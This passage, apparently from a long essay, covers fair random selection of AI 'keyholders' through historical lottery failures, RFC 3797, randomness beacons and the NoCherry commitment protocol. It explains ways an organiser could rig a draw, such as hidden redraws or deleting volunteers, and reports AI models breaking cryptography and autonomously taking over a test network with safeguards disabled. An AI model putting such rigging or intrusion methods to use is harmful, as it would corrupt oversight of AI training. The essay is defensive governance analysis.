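Physical draws can also go wrong inside the container that holds the lots. On 1 December 1969, the United States held a televised lottery to decide the order in which it would call up young men for the war in Vietnam. Officials drew 366 capsules, one for each possible birthday, from a glass bowl. Men born on the first date drawn would be called up first.

Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, reprints a newspaper account of the preparations, which the officer in charge confirmed was basically correct. Over the previous weekend, two officers filled the capsules one month at a time. They put January's in a wooden box, added February's, pushed the two together with a piece of cardboard, and continued this way through the year. This mixed January's capsules with others 11 times but December's only once. One officer shook the box and carried it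 up three flights of stairs, and somebody carried it back down before the draw. On the night, officials poured the capsules into the bowl without stirring them, and the people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

A fair draw would have given each month an average position of about 183. Johnson, Dawes and Conley (2019), in *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?*, quote Fienberg's figures, which fall from 201.2 for January to 121.5 for December. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, reports that 109 of the 183 earliest places in the order of call-up went to birthdays in the second half of the year and 74 to those in the first. A fair draw would produce a gap that large less than once in 2,000 times.

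Millions of people could watch the draw, and a magazine editor had watched the officers load the capsules. Neither safeguard helped, because observers can't easily tell poor mixing from good. Officials also had a precedent for poor mixing from 1940, when they poured 9,000 numbered capsules into a bowl in batches of about 100 and stirred them with a small paddle that witnesses thought was too short to reach deep into the bowl. Fienberg reports that no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws.

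Nobody appears to have intended either result. But an organiser that understood the flaw could exploit it in a keyholder draw by choosing which panels got which numbers. Suppose the 48 panels that would give it control of approvals were numbered 900 to 947, and a slightly lighter ball made the first digit a 9 in 30 per cent of draws instead of 10 per cent. The organiser's chance of control would rise from 4.8 to about 14 per cent, and everyone's code would still appear as often as before. The organiser should therefore not number the panels, or at least should not know which machine and balls the draw will use.

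The government kept the 1969 result but changed the method for the next year. The statistician John Tukey drafted advice for a Senate hearing, though he seems never to have spoken there. "Randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result," Tukey wrote, and people can judge it only by understanding the process. He mainly recommended combining several sources of chance. If two people each toss a coin and the outcome depends on whether the coins match, the odds stay even when one of them uses a two-headed penny.

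Johnson and colleagues recount that officials used one rotating cylinder for dates and another for numbers in the 1970 draw. They loaded both in random orders from the National Bureau of Standards. They did trial runs with black and white capsules to see how long the mixing took, and turned the cylinders for an hour before the draw. Starr found no sign of bias in the result, with 94 of the 182 earliest places going to dates in the first half of the year and 88 to dates in the second.

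Tukey's coin trick suits a keyholder draw well. The organiser could draw three digits from its own machine while a rival institution, such as the parliamentary opposition, drew three from another. They would add each pair of digits and keep the last digit of the sum, so 7 and 5 would give 2. If either machine is fair, and neither side can see the other's digits before it draws, all 1,000 panels are equally likely. A spectator who trusts only one of the two institutions can therefore trust the result. The ten balls in each machine are also much easier to mix than 366 capsules.

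### Fraud and error inside a computer

When a computer draws the numbers, observers cannot watch the draw happen. Hot Lotto, a game that several American states sold together, used a computerised number generator. Eddie Tipton, who worked in information security for the association that ran the game, added code that let him predict the numbers on a few dates each year. The generator worked properly on all other days, so routine statistical tests of its output would have found nothing wrong.

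In December 2010 a ticket that Tipton had bought in Des Moines won a $16.5 million jackpot. The ticket, not the software, led to Tipton's arrest. The people who tried to claim the prize would not say who had bought it, so the Iowa Lottery refused to pay, and years later acquaintances recognised Tipton in a shop's security video. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and admitted to rigging draws in other states. An insider who rigged a keyholder draw to pick a friend would be harder to catch, because the friend would have no prize to claim and would just get a letter offering a seat.

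A programming error spoiled the 2011 draw of the American diversity visa lottery, which lets people from countries with low immigration to the United States apply for residence. Because of the error, more than 90 per cent of the winners were people who had applied in the first two days of a month-long application period. The State Department annulled the draw in May, after about 22,000 people had learned that they had won. Some of them sued to keep their places, but a federal judge ruled against them, and the department held a new draw in July.

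The State Department had good grounds for annulment, since two days out of thirty should have supplied about 7 per cent of the winners. But an organiser that can annul a draw can also draw again. If 40 per cent of the pool is friendly to the organiser, it has a 56 per cent chance of getting a veto from one draw. If it could find an excuse to annul one unwelcome result, its chance would rise to 81 per cent. The law should therefore list the grounds for annulment before the draw, and a body other than the organiser should decide whether they apply.

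### Mexico's Senate draws its judges

In 2024, Mexico's Senate ran a public draw in which it had a stake. The country amended its constitution that September so that voters would elect all federal judges, after the governing party, Morena, and its allies pushed the change through the Senate. About half the lower-court posts would be up for election in June 2025, so the Senate had to decide which judges would face replacement first. It counted vacancies and planned retirements towards the total, then drew numbered balls in a live broadcast on 12 October 2024 to choose about 700 posts.

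The Senate's leaders defended the draw as open and impartial, arguing that the constitution required it, anyone could watch, and no senator could single out a judge who had ruled against the government. Many judges and opposition politicians saw it as a degrading way to end careers, and objected that the Senate was ignoring court orders to halt the reform. Both accounts can be true, since a fair draw would have stopped senators from targeting individual judges, but the majority had already decided that half the judges would lose their posts.

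The second draw selected candidates. Each of the three branches of government had a committee that was supposed to assess applicants, shortlist the best and draw lots among them. In January 2025 the judiciary's committee stopped work, citing a court order, and its members resigned. The federal electoral tribunal told the Senate to complete the committee's selection. On 30 January the Senate drew candidates from the applicants who had met the formal requirements, without assessing their ability.

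Supporters argued that the committee had abandoned its duty and that the Senate was carrying out a tribunal's ruling. Critics replied that the Senate had taken over another branch's task, and that chance had replaced any assessment of who would make a good judge. In Peter Stone's terms, the draw kept out good reasons along with bad ones. The main dispute in both cases was about who had the right to order a draw and from which list, which better lottery balls or more cameras could not have settled.

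A keyholder organiser could face the same accusation if it controlled the timetable. It might hold the draw early, while its own recruits dominated the pool, or skip a check that would have removed some of them. People watching the broadcast would not be able to detect either.

### What is settled before the machine starts

A public draw of keyholders would let spectators answer some questions for themselves, but they would need other evidence for the rest.

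| Question | Can spectators check it? | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| Did anybody choose the winning number? | Mostly | Trial draws, and a second machine that a rival body runs |
| What chance does each code have? | Yes, by counting | The full list, before the draw |
| Did the approved program produce the list? | No | Independent reruns |
| Is each code one real volunteer? | Only their own code | Auditors who can see the names |
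| Are the pool and the quotas fair? | No | Data on the register, the invitations and everyone the organiser rejected |
| Will the people drawn get the keys, and keep them? | No | Checks after the draw |

Only the first question is about the draw itself. The organiser settles the next four before the machine starts, so a spectator who arrives that day cannot influence them. The draw should therefore not begin until the auditors have signed off the list, and the law should let them stop it if they find a fault. In 1969 the fault was already in the box when the broadcast began, and statisticians pointed it out only after the government had its list.

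## Random numbers that anyone can check

People who watch a lottery machine can see that nobody chose the ball, but people who hear the result later have to trust the witnesses. If the organiser uses a published random number instead, anyone can repeat the draw on their own computer, even years afterwards. This suits the draw-and-reject program described earlier, which needs one random seed and no list of 1,000 panels. The procedure has six steps:

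1. The organiser freezes the pool and gives each person in it a number.
2. It publishes the exact program that will turn a random number into a panel.
3. It names a source that will produce a random number at a stated time in the future.
4. Everyone waits for that time.
5. The organiser puts the number into the program and announces the panel.
6. Anyone who doubts the result runs the same program with the same number, and can object before a deadline.

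The order of the steps matters most. If the organiser knew the random number before freezing the pool, it could adjust the pool until the draw produced a panel it liked. If it named the source of the number only after the numbers were published, it could compare several sources and pick the one that suited it best.

### The internet engineers' lottery

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has drawn committees this way for decades. Every year it draws ten eligible volunteers to serve as voting members of the committee that nominates people for its leadership. Many of the volunteers work for companies with a commercial interest in the standards, so the IETF has good reason to avoid suspicion of favouritism. In the mid-1990s it relied on a member of the clergy, according to btw.media's *the nomcom lottery and the insider pool*. The current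 method comes from *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), better known as RFC 3797.

The committee's chair, who has no vote, names three or four future sources of numbers, such as state lotteries. Once the results are out, a program does the following:

1. It sorts the numbers from each source from smallest to largest, puts a full stop after each number and a slash after each source, and joins everything into one line of text, the key string.
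2. It adds a counter to both ends of the key string, starting at zero, and hashes the result. RFC 3797 uses a hash function called MD5, which turns any text into a 128-bit number that looks random.
3. It divides that number by the size of the pool, *P*. The remainder plus one is the position on the list of the first person chosen.
4. It crosses that person off, raises the counter by one, hashes again, divides by *P* − 1, and counts along the remaining names. It repeats this until every seat has a name.

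The sorting prevents arguments, because newspapers sometimes print lottery results in the order of the draw and sometimes in numerical order.

Eastlake gives an example with 25 names and three invented sources: a four-digit lottery (9319), the winning horses at a racecourse (2, 5, 12, 8 and 10) and a six-number lottery (9, 18, 26, 34, 41 and 45). The key string is `9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./`. Dividing the first hash by 25 leaves 16, which selects the 17th name, Lee. Dividing the second by 24 leaves 6, which selects the seventh remaining name, Doc. Dividing the third by 23 leaves 1, which selects the second, Mary. Dividing the fourth by 22 leaves 13, which selects the 14th, Charity, who was originally 16th but moved up two places when Doc and Mary were removed. Changing any one of the lottery numbers would have changed every hash and, almost certainly, most of the committee.

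The method also works for other choices. In 2003 the body that coordinates internet names and numbers used an earlier version to pick the prefix that marks domain names in non-Latin scripts, so that nobody could guess the prefix and claim valuable names in advance.

In July 2026 the IETF applied the method to 168 volunteers, using lotteries from New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) lists the winning numbers, the key string and the hash for each pick, which is all a sceptic needs to check the draw. The program had to pick 13 people to fill ten seats. Five of the 13 gave Huawei as their employer, and the rules allow only two members with the same affiliation, so the chair skipped three of them. The volunteers had written the company's name in several ways, some naming its Irish or international subsidiaries,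 and somebody had to decide that these counted as one employer. The decision was sensible, but it affected who got a seat and was made after the random numbers were out. A keyholder organiser should settle such questions before it freezes the list.

### What a second draw is worth

A hidden redraw is the main danger when a computer makes the draw. The organiser runs the lottery several times in secret and publishes only the result it prefers. If a single draw has a chance *q* of giving it control, the chance that at least one of *g* independent draws does so is

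1 − (1 − *q*)^*g*.

If 40 per cent of a large pool is friendly to the organiser, a single draw has a 5.7 per cent chance of giving the organiser control of approvals. If the organiser secretly makes 20 draws, the chance that at least one gives control is 1 − 0.943^20, or about 69 per cent.

| Secret attempts | Control of approvals, 40% of pool friendly | Veto, 20% friendly | Control of approvals, 20% friendly |
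|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 7% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 26% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 69% | 78% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 44% |

In the last two columns, the pool has the same share of friendly people as the public in the earlier examples. One draw from a representative pool is very unlikely to give the organiser control of approvals, but a laptop can make 1,000 draws quickly. Hidden redraws can therefore undo the work of recruiting a fair pool.

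The organiser can also get extra attempts without running anything in secret, by making choices after it knows the random numbers. RFC 3797 rules out several of these choices.

Eastlake insists that nobody add or remove a name once the numbered list is public. Removing one changes the number by which the program divides, and so probably changes every pick. If someone's eligibility is in doubt, the name stays on the list and the chair skips it if the program picks it, so a doubtful name affects one seat at most. If a keyholder organiser could instead disqualify volunteers and remove them from the list after the lottery, removing one person, two people, three people and so on would each produce a practically new panel. With 20 volunteers it could plausibly disqualify, the organiser would have 20 extra draws to choose from.

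Eastlake also wants the chair to reject automatically any complaint that arrives after the deadline from a volunteer left off the list. That rule is reasonable among engineers who read the same mailing list. But in a keyholder lottery, an organiser could drop people from the pool, wait for the deadline to pass and then reject their complaints as late. The organiser should have to write to each volunteer personally before freezing the list, with enough time for them to complain.

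The source of the numbers can leave room for choice too. The IETF has had trouble with share prices and trading volumes, because exchanges suspend trading, companies merge or split their shares, and a newspaper may switch from printing volumes in thousands to printing them in hundreds. When this happens, Eastlake sees little alternative to trusting the chair to choose reasonably and in good faith. But a keyholder organiser who can choose between two readings of a share price can choose between two panels, which would raise the organiser's chance of controlling approvals from 5.7 to 11 per cent.

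*Bitcoin Beacon* (Bentov, Gabizon and Zuckerman, 2016) points out that if the stakes were high enough, an attacker might also bribe the person who controls the display of stock prices to alter the last digits. Adding a second stock exchange may not help, since someone at the exchange that closes later can see the first one's prices before choosing which digits to alter. For the same reason, Eastlake recommends that the last source be a strong one that supplies much of the randomness.

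Eastlake prefers government lotteries because they happen on time, and because anyone who rigged one would almost certainly be after the prize money. The second reason is weaker for choosing keyholders, because control over the largest AI training runs might be worth more than any jackpot, and Eddie Tipton showed that an insider can rig a lottery. Using lotteries from several countries makes the result harder to rig. Eastlake suggests three or four sources and considers ten too many, because each one raises the risk that a cancelled or delayed draw will force somebody to improvise.

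The timing of the sources has also caused complaints. In July 2025, after feedback from members, the chair moved all four lotteries to dates after the deadline for contesting the list, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025). A year later, a new chair published an updated list of sources on 8 July, the same day as the final list of volunteers and the first lottery. Nobody could have exploited this, because three more lotteries were still to come. But a keyholder organiser would avoid an argument by leaving several clear days between the final list of volunteers and the first lottery.

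### How much randomness a panel needs

Randomness comes in bits, and one bit is the equivalent of one toss of a fair coin. If every possible panel of *N* people from a pool of *P* is to have the same chance, the source has to supply

log₂ C(*P*, *N*) bits,

where C(*P*, *N*) is the number of possible panels.

| Draw | Possible panels | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from 100 (the IETF in 2004) | 17 trillion | 44 |
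| 12 from 120, with the imaginary country's quotas | about 600 trillion | 49 |
| 12 from 120, without quotas | about 10 quadrillion | 53 |
| 12 from 1,000, without quotas | about 2 octillion | 91 |

With too few random bits, some panels can never come up, and whether one person gets a seat may depend on whether another does. Hashing the lottery numbers does not help, because it spreads out their randomness but cannot add any. A small shortfall is harmless, though, and Eastlake regards 40 bits as enough for the IETF in practice. In a draft revision of RFC 3797, Eastlake (2024) estimates that the five regular numbers of an American Powerball draw supply about 24 bits, so three such lotteries would cover a pool of 120 and four a pool of 1,000.

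A very weak source of randomness would give the organiser a small advantage. A four-digit lottery has only 10,000 possible results, about 13 bits. Before the draw, an organiser could run the program on all 10,000, count how many gave it control, and repeat this for a million orderings of the list. If 40 per cent of the pool were friendly to the organiser, the best ordering would raise its chance of controlling approvals from 5.7 to about 6.8 per cent. With 53 bits, the differences between orderings practically disappear. A rule that fixes the order, such as alphabetical by surname, also stops the organiser from choosing a favourable one and costs nothing.

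### Beacons and whom they ask people to trust

Lotteries take place a few times a week, and somebody has to copy the results correctly. A randomness beacon publishes numbers that computers can read directly. The computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed the idea in 1983. Raikwar and Gligoroski (2022), in *SoK*, review the many designs that followed. Each design depends on a different assumption about who is honest or what attackers can do.

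The NIST beacon, which the Bundestag used to pick municipalities, has a single operator. It generates its numbers from a quantum-mechanical effect, and users have to trust that nobody at NIST chooses the numbers or knows them in advance. Statistical tests can't verify this. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (Amer, Chakrabarti et al., 2025) describes an attacker who replaces the generator with a memory stick full of random numbers from an earlier, honest run. The output looks perfectly random, but the attacker knows all of it. According to Raikwar and Gligoroski, such services lost public trust after people learned that a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA) had a backdoor. If an American keyholder panel used the beacon, NIST would belong to the same government that might be running the lottery. Any other country would have to rely on a foreign power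 with an obvious interest in AI.

Quantum computers can now produce random numbers with evidence that they were freshly generated, which would expose numbers read from the memory stick. But in the protocol researchers have tested, checking that evidence took some of the world's largest supercomputers, so few citizens could repeat the check themselves.

drand, a beacon run by a consortium called the League of Entropy, divides the work among many operators. Each holds a share of a secret signing key. In every round, a minimum number of them sign, much as keyholders would, and a program combines their contributions into one signature and hashes it to get the random value. One of drand's networks does this every three seconds. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, explain that each round has only one valid signature,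 so the operators have nothing to choose between. Users have to assume that fewer than the minimum number of operators collude. If enough did, they could work out future values early, but they still couldn't change one.

In a commit-and-reveal scheme, the parties to a dispute make the random number themselves. Each picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are published, everyone reveals their number and a program adds them up. One honest party is enough, in principle, to make the total unpredictable. But the last party to reveal can calculate the total before anyone else and, if it dislikes the result, withhold its number and blame a computer failure. If the others go ahead without that number, the last party has chosen between two draws. Three colluding parties who reveal last can choose among eight, by withholding any combination of their numbers.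 That would raise an organiser's chance of controlling approvals from 5.7 to 38 per cent.

Karamuk and colleagues reject RANDAO, the random number scheme of the Ethereum blockchain, because it has this weakness. In some other schemes, each party gives the others encrypted shares of its secret number, so that they can reconstruct the number if that party withholds it. This works as long as enough of the parties are honest.

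Delay functions deal with the last revealer by making the calculation slow. A delay function takes a fixed number of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, so extra processors do not speed it up. Checking the answer is quick. Suppose the parties have ten minutes to reveal their numbers, and turning the total into a random value takes an hour. The last party then has to decide whether to reveal before it can know the result. This depends on an assumption about hardware, because a party with a computer more than six times as fast as expected could still cheat. Raikwar and Gligoroski note that in some of these designs, whoever has the fastest processor always learns the result first.

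Bitcoin has no operator to trust, because thousands of computers compete to add each block of transactions to its public record. Each block contains unpredictable data that can supply random numbers. But the winner of a block can give up the reward and discard the block if its data would produce an unwelcome result. Bentov and colleagues prove that if an attacker's budget is limited, combining enough blocks can make the bias as small as desired. If the budget is unlimited and the attacker has a share *p* of the computing power, no method can guarantee a bias below *p* ÷ 12, even for a single coin toss. A government that badly wanted the keys might well accept the lost rewards.

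The program that draws keyholders can hash several sources of randomness together, so the draw doesn't depend on just one. The best order is lotteries first and drand last. A corrupt lottery official then has to rig the balls before the drand value exists, without knowing which numbers to aim for. Corrupt drand operators who know their value in advance can't change it or predict the lottery. The draw is therefore safe if either source is honest. In the opposite order, a corrupt lottery official could look at the drand value and choose the balls to suit it.

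### A pool that has to stay secret

The IETF publishes its volunteers' names, but a keyholder organiser shouldn't, for the reasons given earlier. It therefore needs a way to prove that it froze the pool without revealing who is in it.

Karamuk and colleagues published a protocol for a similar problem, called NoCherry, in November 2026. The owner of a private set of test questions for AI systems wants to show outsiders a sample, and the outsiders want to know that it is a random sample and not the best questions. NoCherry works as follows:

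1. The owner adds a secret random number, called a salt, to each question's hash and hashes the result. This gives a commitment to each question.
2. The owner puts the commitments in a list, adds the number of the current drand round, and signs the list.
3. The owner sends the list to several independent servers. Each server records when the list arrived, and accepts it only if the drand value for two rounds later does not exist yet.
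4. A program combines that later value with a hash of the list to select the sample.
5. The servers sign receipts, and the owner reveals the selected questions and their salts. Anyone can check that they match the commitments.

To backdate a list, the owner would need the help of every server whose receipt the outsiders require, so one honest server is enough.

The owner could still register many lists of the same questions, in different orders or with different salts, and publish only the one with the most favourable sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the advantage for 1,000 questions, ten of them bad, and a sample of 100. A single draw misses all ten bad questions 35 per cent of the time. If the owner secretly makes five attempts, at least one misses all ten 88 per cent of the time. To prevent this, each server accepts only one list under a given name, and the outsiders decide beforehand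 which name and which servers count.

The owner sees the result first, so it could still cheat by abandoning a draw it dislikes, claiming that a server had failed, and starting again under a new name. To prevent this, the outsiders ask all the servers what they registered under the old name. If a list exists, it counts, and the audit fails unless the owner can produce a full set of receipts for it.

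In a keyholder draw, each item on the list would be a volunteer's record, with their name, proof of identity and quota characteristics. The salts would be essential because names are easy to guess. Without salts, anyone with a copy of the electoral roll could hash likely records and see which were in the pool. The organiser would give each volunteer the salt for their own record, so they could find their entry on the published list but nobody else's.

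The law would specify the draw's name (such as "keyholder draw 2030") and the servers, which could belong to a court, the largest opposition party, a university and a foreign standards body. Adding servers makes collusion harder, but any server's operator could delay the draw by refusing to sign a receipt, so the list should be short.

NoCherry's two rounds last about six seconds, which is too short for a national lottery. In tests by Karamuk and colleagues, servers accepted only 70 per cent of the lists whose senders relied on a public relay for the current round, because the relay often lagged. A country that draws keyholders every year or two could register the list two weeks before the lotteries and the drand round that will decide the draw. If a server failed to respond, the organiser could resend the same list while the result was still unknown, so a technical fault would never be an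 excuse for a second draw. The organiser could also print the list's hash in newspapers.

On the day of the draw, the lottery numbers, the drand value and the hash of the list would together form the seed for the draw-and-reject program. If the published list showed each volunteer's quota categories beside their commitment, anyone could repeat the draw without knowing any names. Where a rare combination of categories might identify somebody, the organiser could show that part of the list only to auditors. After the draw, it would open the 12 selected records to the auditors and keep the other 108 secret.

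NoCherry cannot show that the organiser registered every volunteer, and for keyholders this limit matters more than any of its technical details. Karamuk and colleagues say that a random sample shows the quality of the committed items, "not that nothing was left out". Suppose 120 people volunteer and 24 of them, a fifth, are friendly to the organiser. Before registering the list, the organiser secretly deletes 60 of the other 96. Every commitment, receipt and random number would still pass every check, but the remaining pool of 60 would be 40 per cent friendly, and the organiser's chance of a veto would rise from about 7 per cent to 56 per cent or slightly more.

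Volunteers are the best protection against deletions from the list. If each one gets a signed receipt on accepting the invitation and later looks for their entry, a deleted volunteer can prove that something is wrong. Only a few need to check. If each of the 60 deleted volunteers has a one in ten chance of checking, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9^60, or 99.8 per cent. But receipts don't protect people who never got an invitation, or whom the organiser turned away on a pretext before they could join the pool.

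### An organiser with frontier AI

The people who already run the most powerful AI systems have the most to gain from controlling the keys. An organiser might therefore have access to such a system, or have a friend who does.

AI systems have recently become good at breaking cryptography. HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a better way to attack it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours, cost about $100,000, and involved one researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, the work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme,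 according to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026). HAWK was not yet in use, and the same research made only small gains against SHA-1, an old hash function.

In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents analyse published cryptographic designs and found eight that did not meet their stated claims. One was a commitment scheme that can open to any message, so a lottery organiser using it could commit to a pool, wait for the random number, and then reveal whichever pool gave it the panel it wanted. Salted hashes made with a standard function such as SHA-256 are less elegant than many newer schemes, but researchers have studied them far more.

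The beacon may be at risk too. In early December 2026, the NSA warned of recent discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) identifies it as elliptic curve cryptography, the family that includes drand's signatures and those on NoCherry's receipts. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that unreleased models had found the weaknesses, but did not name the affected algorithms. drand's users therefore can't yet tell whether its curve is safe. Someone who could calculate drand's secret key from its public key would know every future value. They still could not change those values or predict a lottery, which is a strong reason to combine drand with a lottery. But someone who could also forge the servers'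 signatures could fake a receipt for a list that they wrote after the draw.

The cryptography should therefore be easy to replace. The law should name the algorithm that selects the panel, but let independent experts choose the hash function and signature scheme and review that choice before each draw. The organiser could also publish hashes of the pool from two unrelated functions, so that a forged pool would have to match both. It could likewise ask the servers to sign with two unrelated schemes. Nobody should be able to change these choices after the list is frozen, because a new hash function would produce a new panel.

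The IETF's July 2026 draw still used MD5, although Eastlake's draft had proposed a method based on SHA-256 in 2024. This probably did no harm. MD5 is unsafe because people can construct two different texts with the same hash, but the text in the IETF's draw comes from the lotteries, so nobody can construct it. MD5 would be a serious mistake for a commitment to the pool, because the organiser writes that text.

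An organiser might find it easier to break into a computer than to break a hash function. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could break into a simulated company network that had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. It also lists reasons for caution: the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. A well-defended auditor would be a harder target. But an organiser that controlled its own model could also switch off the safeguards, and its staff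 would have a head start on any system they already used.

Repeating the draw on other computers protects the final step against such an attack. The random numbers are public and the program is short, so to hide the change, an intruder who altered the announced panel would also have to break into every computer that repeated the draw. The official checks should run on different makes of computer, disconnected from the internet, using programs that separate teams wrote from the same published description. Karamuk and colleagues tested NoCherry similarly, by comparing its results with those of an independently written version.

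Repeating the calculation can't protect the records that go into it. If an intruder deleted 60 volunteers the night before the freeze, anyone who repeated the calculation would still get the same result as the official draw. The volunteers' receipts should therefore be on paper.

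## Replacing members who leave or are removed

The safeguards described so far protect only the choice of the first 12 keyholders. Over a term of a year or two, some of them will fall ill, change jobs, lose interest or break a rule, and need replacing. An organiser that has six friendly members and can pick the replacements itself needs only two vacancies among the other six to control every approval.

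The organiser may not have to wait long for two of the six members who aren't friendly to it to leave. If members leave at random, there is a 73 per cent chance that at least two of the first four to leave will be from that group. The organiser loses no support when friendly members leave, because it replaces them with other friendly people.

The table below assumes a fair first draw from a pool in which a fifth of people are friendly. The organiser then fills every vacancy with a friendly person. In the last two columns, the organiser can also choose who leaves, for example by finding grounds to remove people.

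| Vacancies | Veto, random departures | Control of approvals, random departures | Veto, organiser picks who leaves | Control of approvals, organiser picks who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 0.06% | 7% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 32% | 0.6% | 44% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 83% | 5.6% | 93% | 21% |
| 6 | 100% | 34% | 100% | 73% |

If a fair draw from the same pool fills each vacancy instead, random departures do not change the original odds. But an organiser that can remove people can keep forcing new draws. If six members were already friendly, it could remove one of the others, then remove each replacement until the draw produced a friendly one. Repeating this would give it eight friendly members after ten removals on average.

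### Ireland's replacement members

The Irish Citizens' Assembly lost members at about the same rate as a panel of 12 with six vacancies. It met from October 2016 to April 2018 to consider five topics, including the constitution's restrictions on abortion. It had 99 citizen members and a chair, the retired judge Mary Laffoy. The motion that set it up, in the Oireachtas' *Citizens' Assembly* (2016), allowed substitutes who met the same selection criteria as the original members.

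The polling company RED C recruited members for the Citizens' Assembly, which published the method. RED C divided the country into 15 regions, picked small electoral districts at regular intervals from the census list, and sent an interviewer to each. The interviewer started at a random address, called at every *n*th house, and chose one person at random in each household. There were quotas for sex, age and social class. Half the recruits in each district became members and half became substitutes, so the Assembly began with 99 of each. Interviewers could not accept people who volunteered, or sign up friends or relatives together.

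The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of Members* records 53 replacements by January 2018, so 152 people had held the 99 seats. Twenty of the 53 people replaced had agreed to serve but never came to a meeting. Most withdrawals were for personal reasons, such as illness or a change of job. At the same rate, a panel of 12 would need about six replacements in its first 15 months, or four if everyone turned up at least once. The Irish members were unpaid, so paid keyholders might stay longer.

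Despite the 99 substitutes, RED C had to find new people as the Assembly went on. After the November 2017 meeting, it had to recruit 13 over Christmas. According to RTÉ's *Citizens' Assembly agreed with recruiters' pay rise*, the Assembly accepted higher pay for the recruiters because the search was late and complex. Three recruiters found six of the new members by the agreed method. According to RED C's audit, quoted by Newstalk, a fourth found the other seven by asking family and friends whether they knew anyone who fitted the criteria, then interviewing those people by phone. Nothing suggests that the recruiter cared how these seven would vote.

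All seven attended the meeting of 13 and 14 January 2018 and voted. Afterwards the Assembly's staff ran random checks on whether RED C had followed the agreed method, then raised the matter with the company, which audited its own work. On 21 February, more than five weeks after the vote, the Assembly published the findings and said the seven would take no further part.

RED C's own check should have caught them. The first question in its *Validation Questions*, a script for follow-up calls to the first recruits in 2016, is how the interviewer approached them. If the answer was a phone call or a friend's recommendation, the caller had to end the interview and alert the office at once. But a recruitment company has little to gain from finding such answers, and the client's check caught them instead. RED C's audit concluded that the incident was isolated. The Pro Life Campaign was not satisfied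 and demanded a full audit of the recruitment, according to the Irish Examiner's *Pro Life Campaign calls for full audit of Citizen's Assembly recruitment process*.

The members had voted on 11 questions, some with several parts, about how Ireland holds referendums. Seven of the 84 people who voted should not have been there. In the Citizens' Assembly's *The Manner in which Referenda are Held & Fixed Term Parliaments* (2018), Laffoy concluded that nobody could now determine the majority view on four points, because the lead on each was under 14 votes.

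If seven properly recruited people had sat in those seats and voted the other way, the lead would have changed by 14, twice their number. This test is stricter than just removing the seven votes. On early voting, 45 people were in favour and about 35 against. Removing seven votes from the winning side would have left it ahead by 38 to 35, but switching them to the other side would have made it lose by 38 to 42. The remaining recommendations had larger leads, such as 57 to 27, and stood. The Journal's *Seven people who took part in the last Citizens' Assembly* reported that the Assembly would not hold the meeting again.

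Seven votes out of 84 are the same share as one seat out of 12. By Laffoy's test, one wrongly chosen keyholder could cast doubt on any approval with exactly eight signatures and any refusal with exactly seven. Ireland could drop four recommendations from a report, but nobody can undo a finished training run, so all checks on a replacement have to be complete before that person receives a key.

It would also help to draw replacements from the original pool instead of recruiting new people for each vacancy. A recruiter who urgently needs a few people of a particular age and class in a particular district has an obvious reason to ask around among contacts rather than recruit at random. A keyholder organiser would still have 108 already-checked volunteers from the original pool of 120. Some would have lost interest, so it should ask them every few months whether they are still available, and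 record the answers before it knows of any vacancy.

### The next name on the list

The simplest way to choose among the 108 is to have the original draw pick more people than there are seats. The IETF's program, for instance, can do this, which produces an ordered list of reserves. When a seat becomes vacant, the next person on the list takes it, so the organiser has nothing to decide.

However, everyone can see who is next. Eastlake points out in the draft revision of the IETF's method that a person who wins a seat can hand it to a known person by declining to serve, and adds that some people in the IETF consider this a problem and others do not. It would certainly be a problem for keyholders, because a company that had bribed the first reserve would need only one resignation to get that person a seat.

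The next reserve on the list may not fit the quotas, in which case the organiser would have to take the first one who did. The successor would then depend on which member had left, so anyone with the list could work out whom to push out to seat a particular reserve.

### A fresh draw for each vacancy

Eastlake's remedy is a new draw from the remaining pool, with random values that the committee's chair fixes in advance but reveals one at a time. The values form a hash chain, in which each is the hash of the one before:

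1. Before the first draw, the chair chooses a secret random number *R*, for example by rolling dice.
2. The chair hashes *R*, hashes the result, and so on, *N* times in all. Eastlake considers about 20 times enough for the IETF. Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, so a value late in the chain does not reveal the earlier ones.
3. The chair publishes only the last value, H^*N*(*R*), when naming the lotteries that will decide the draw. The program combines this value with the lottery numbers to select the committee.
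4. If somebody declines, the chair publishes the value before it, H^(*N* − 1)(*R*). Anyone can hash this once and check that the result is the value already published.
5. The program combines the new value with the original lottery numbers and draws from the people still in the pool. The next redraw uses H^(*N* − 2)(*R*), and so on.

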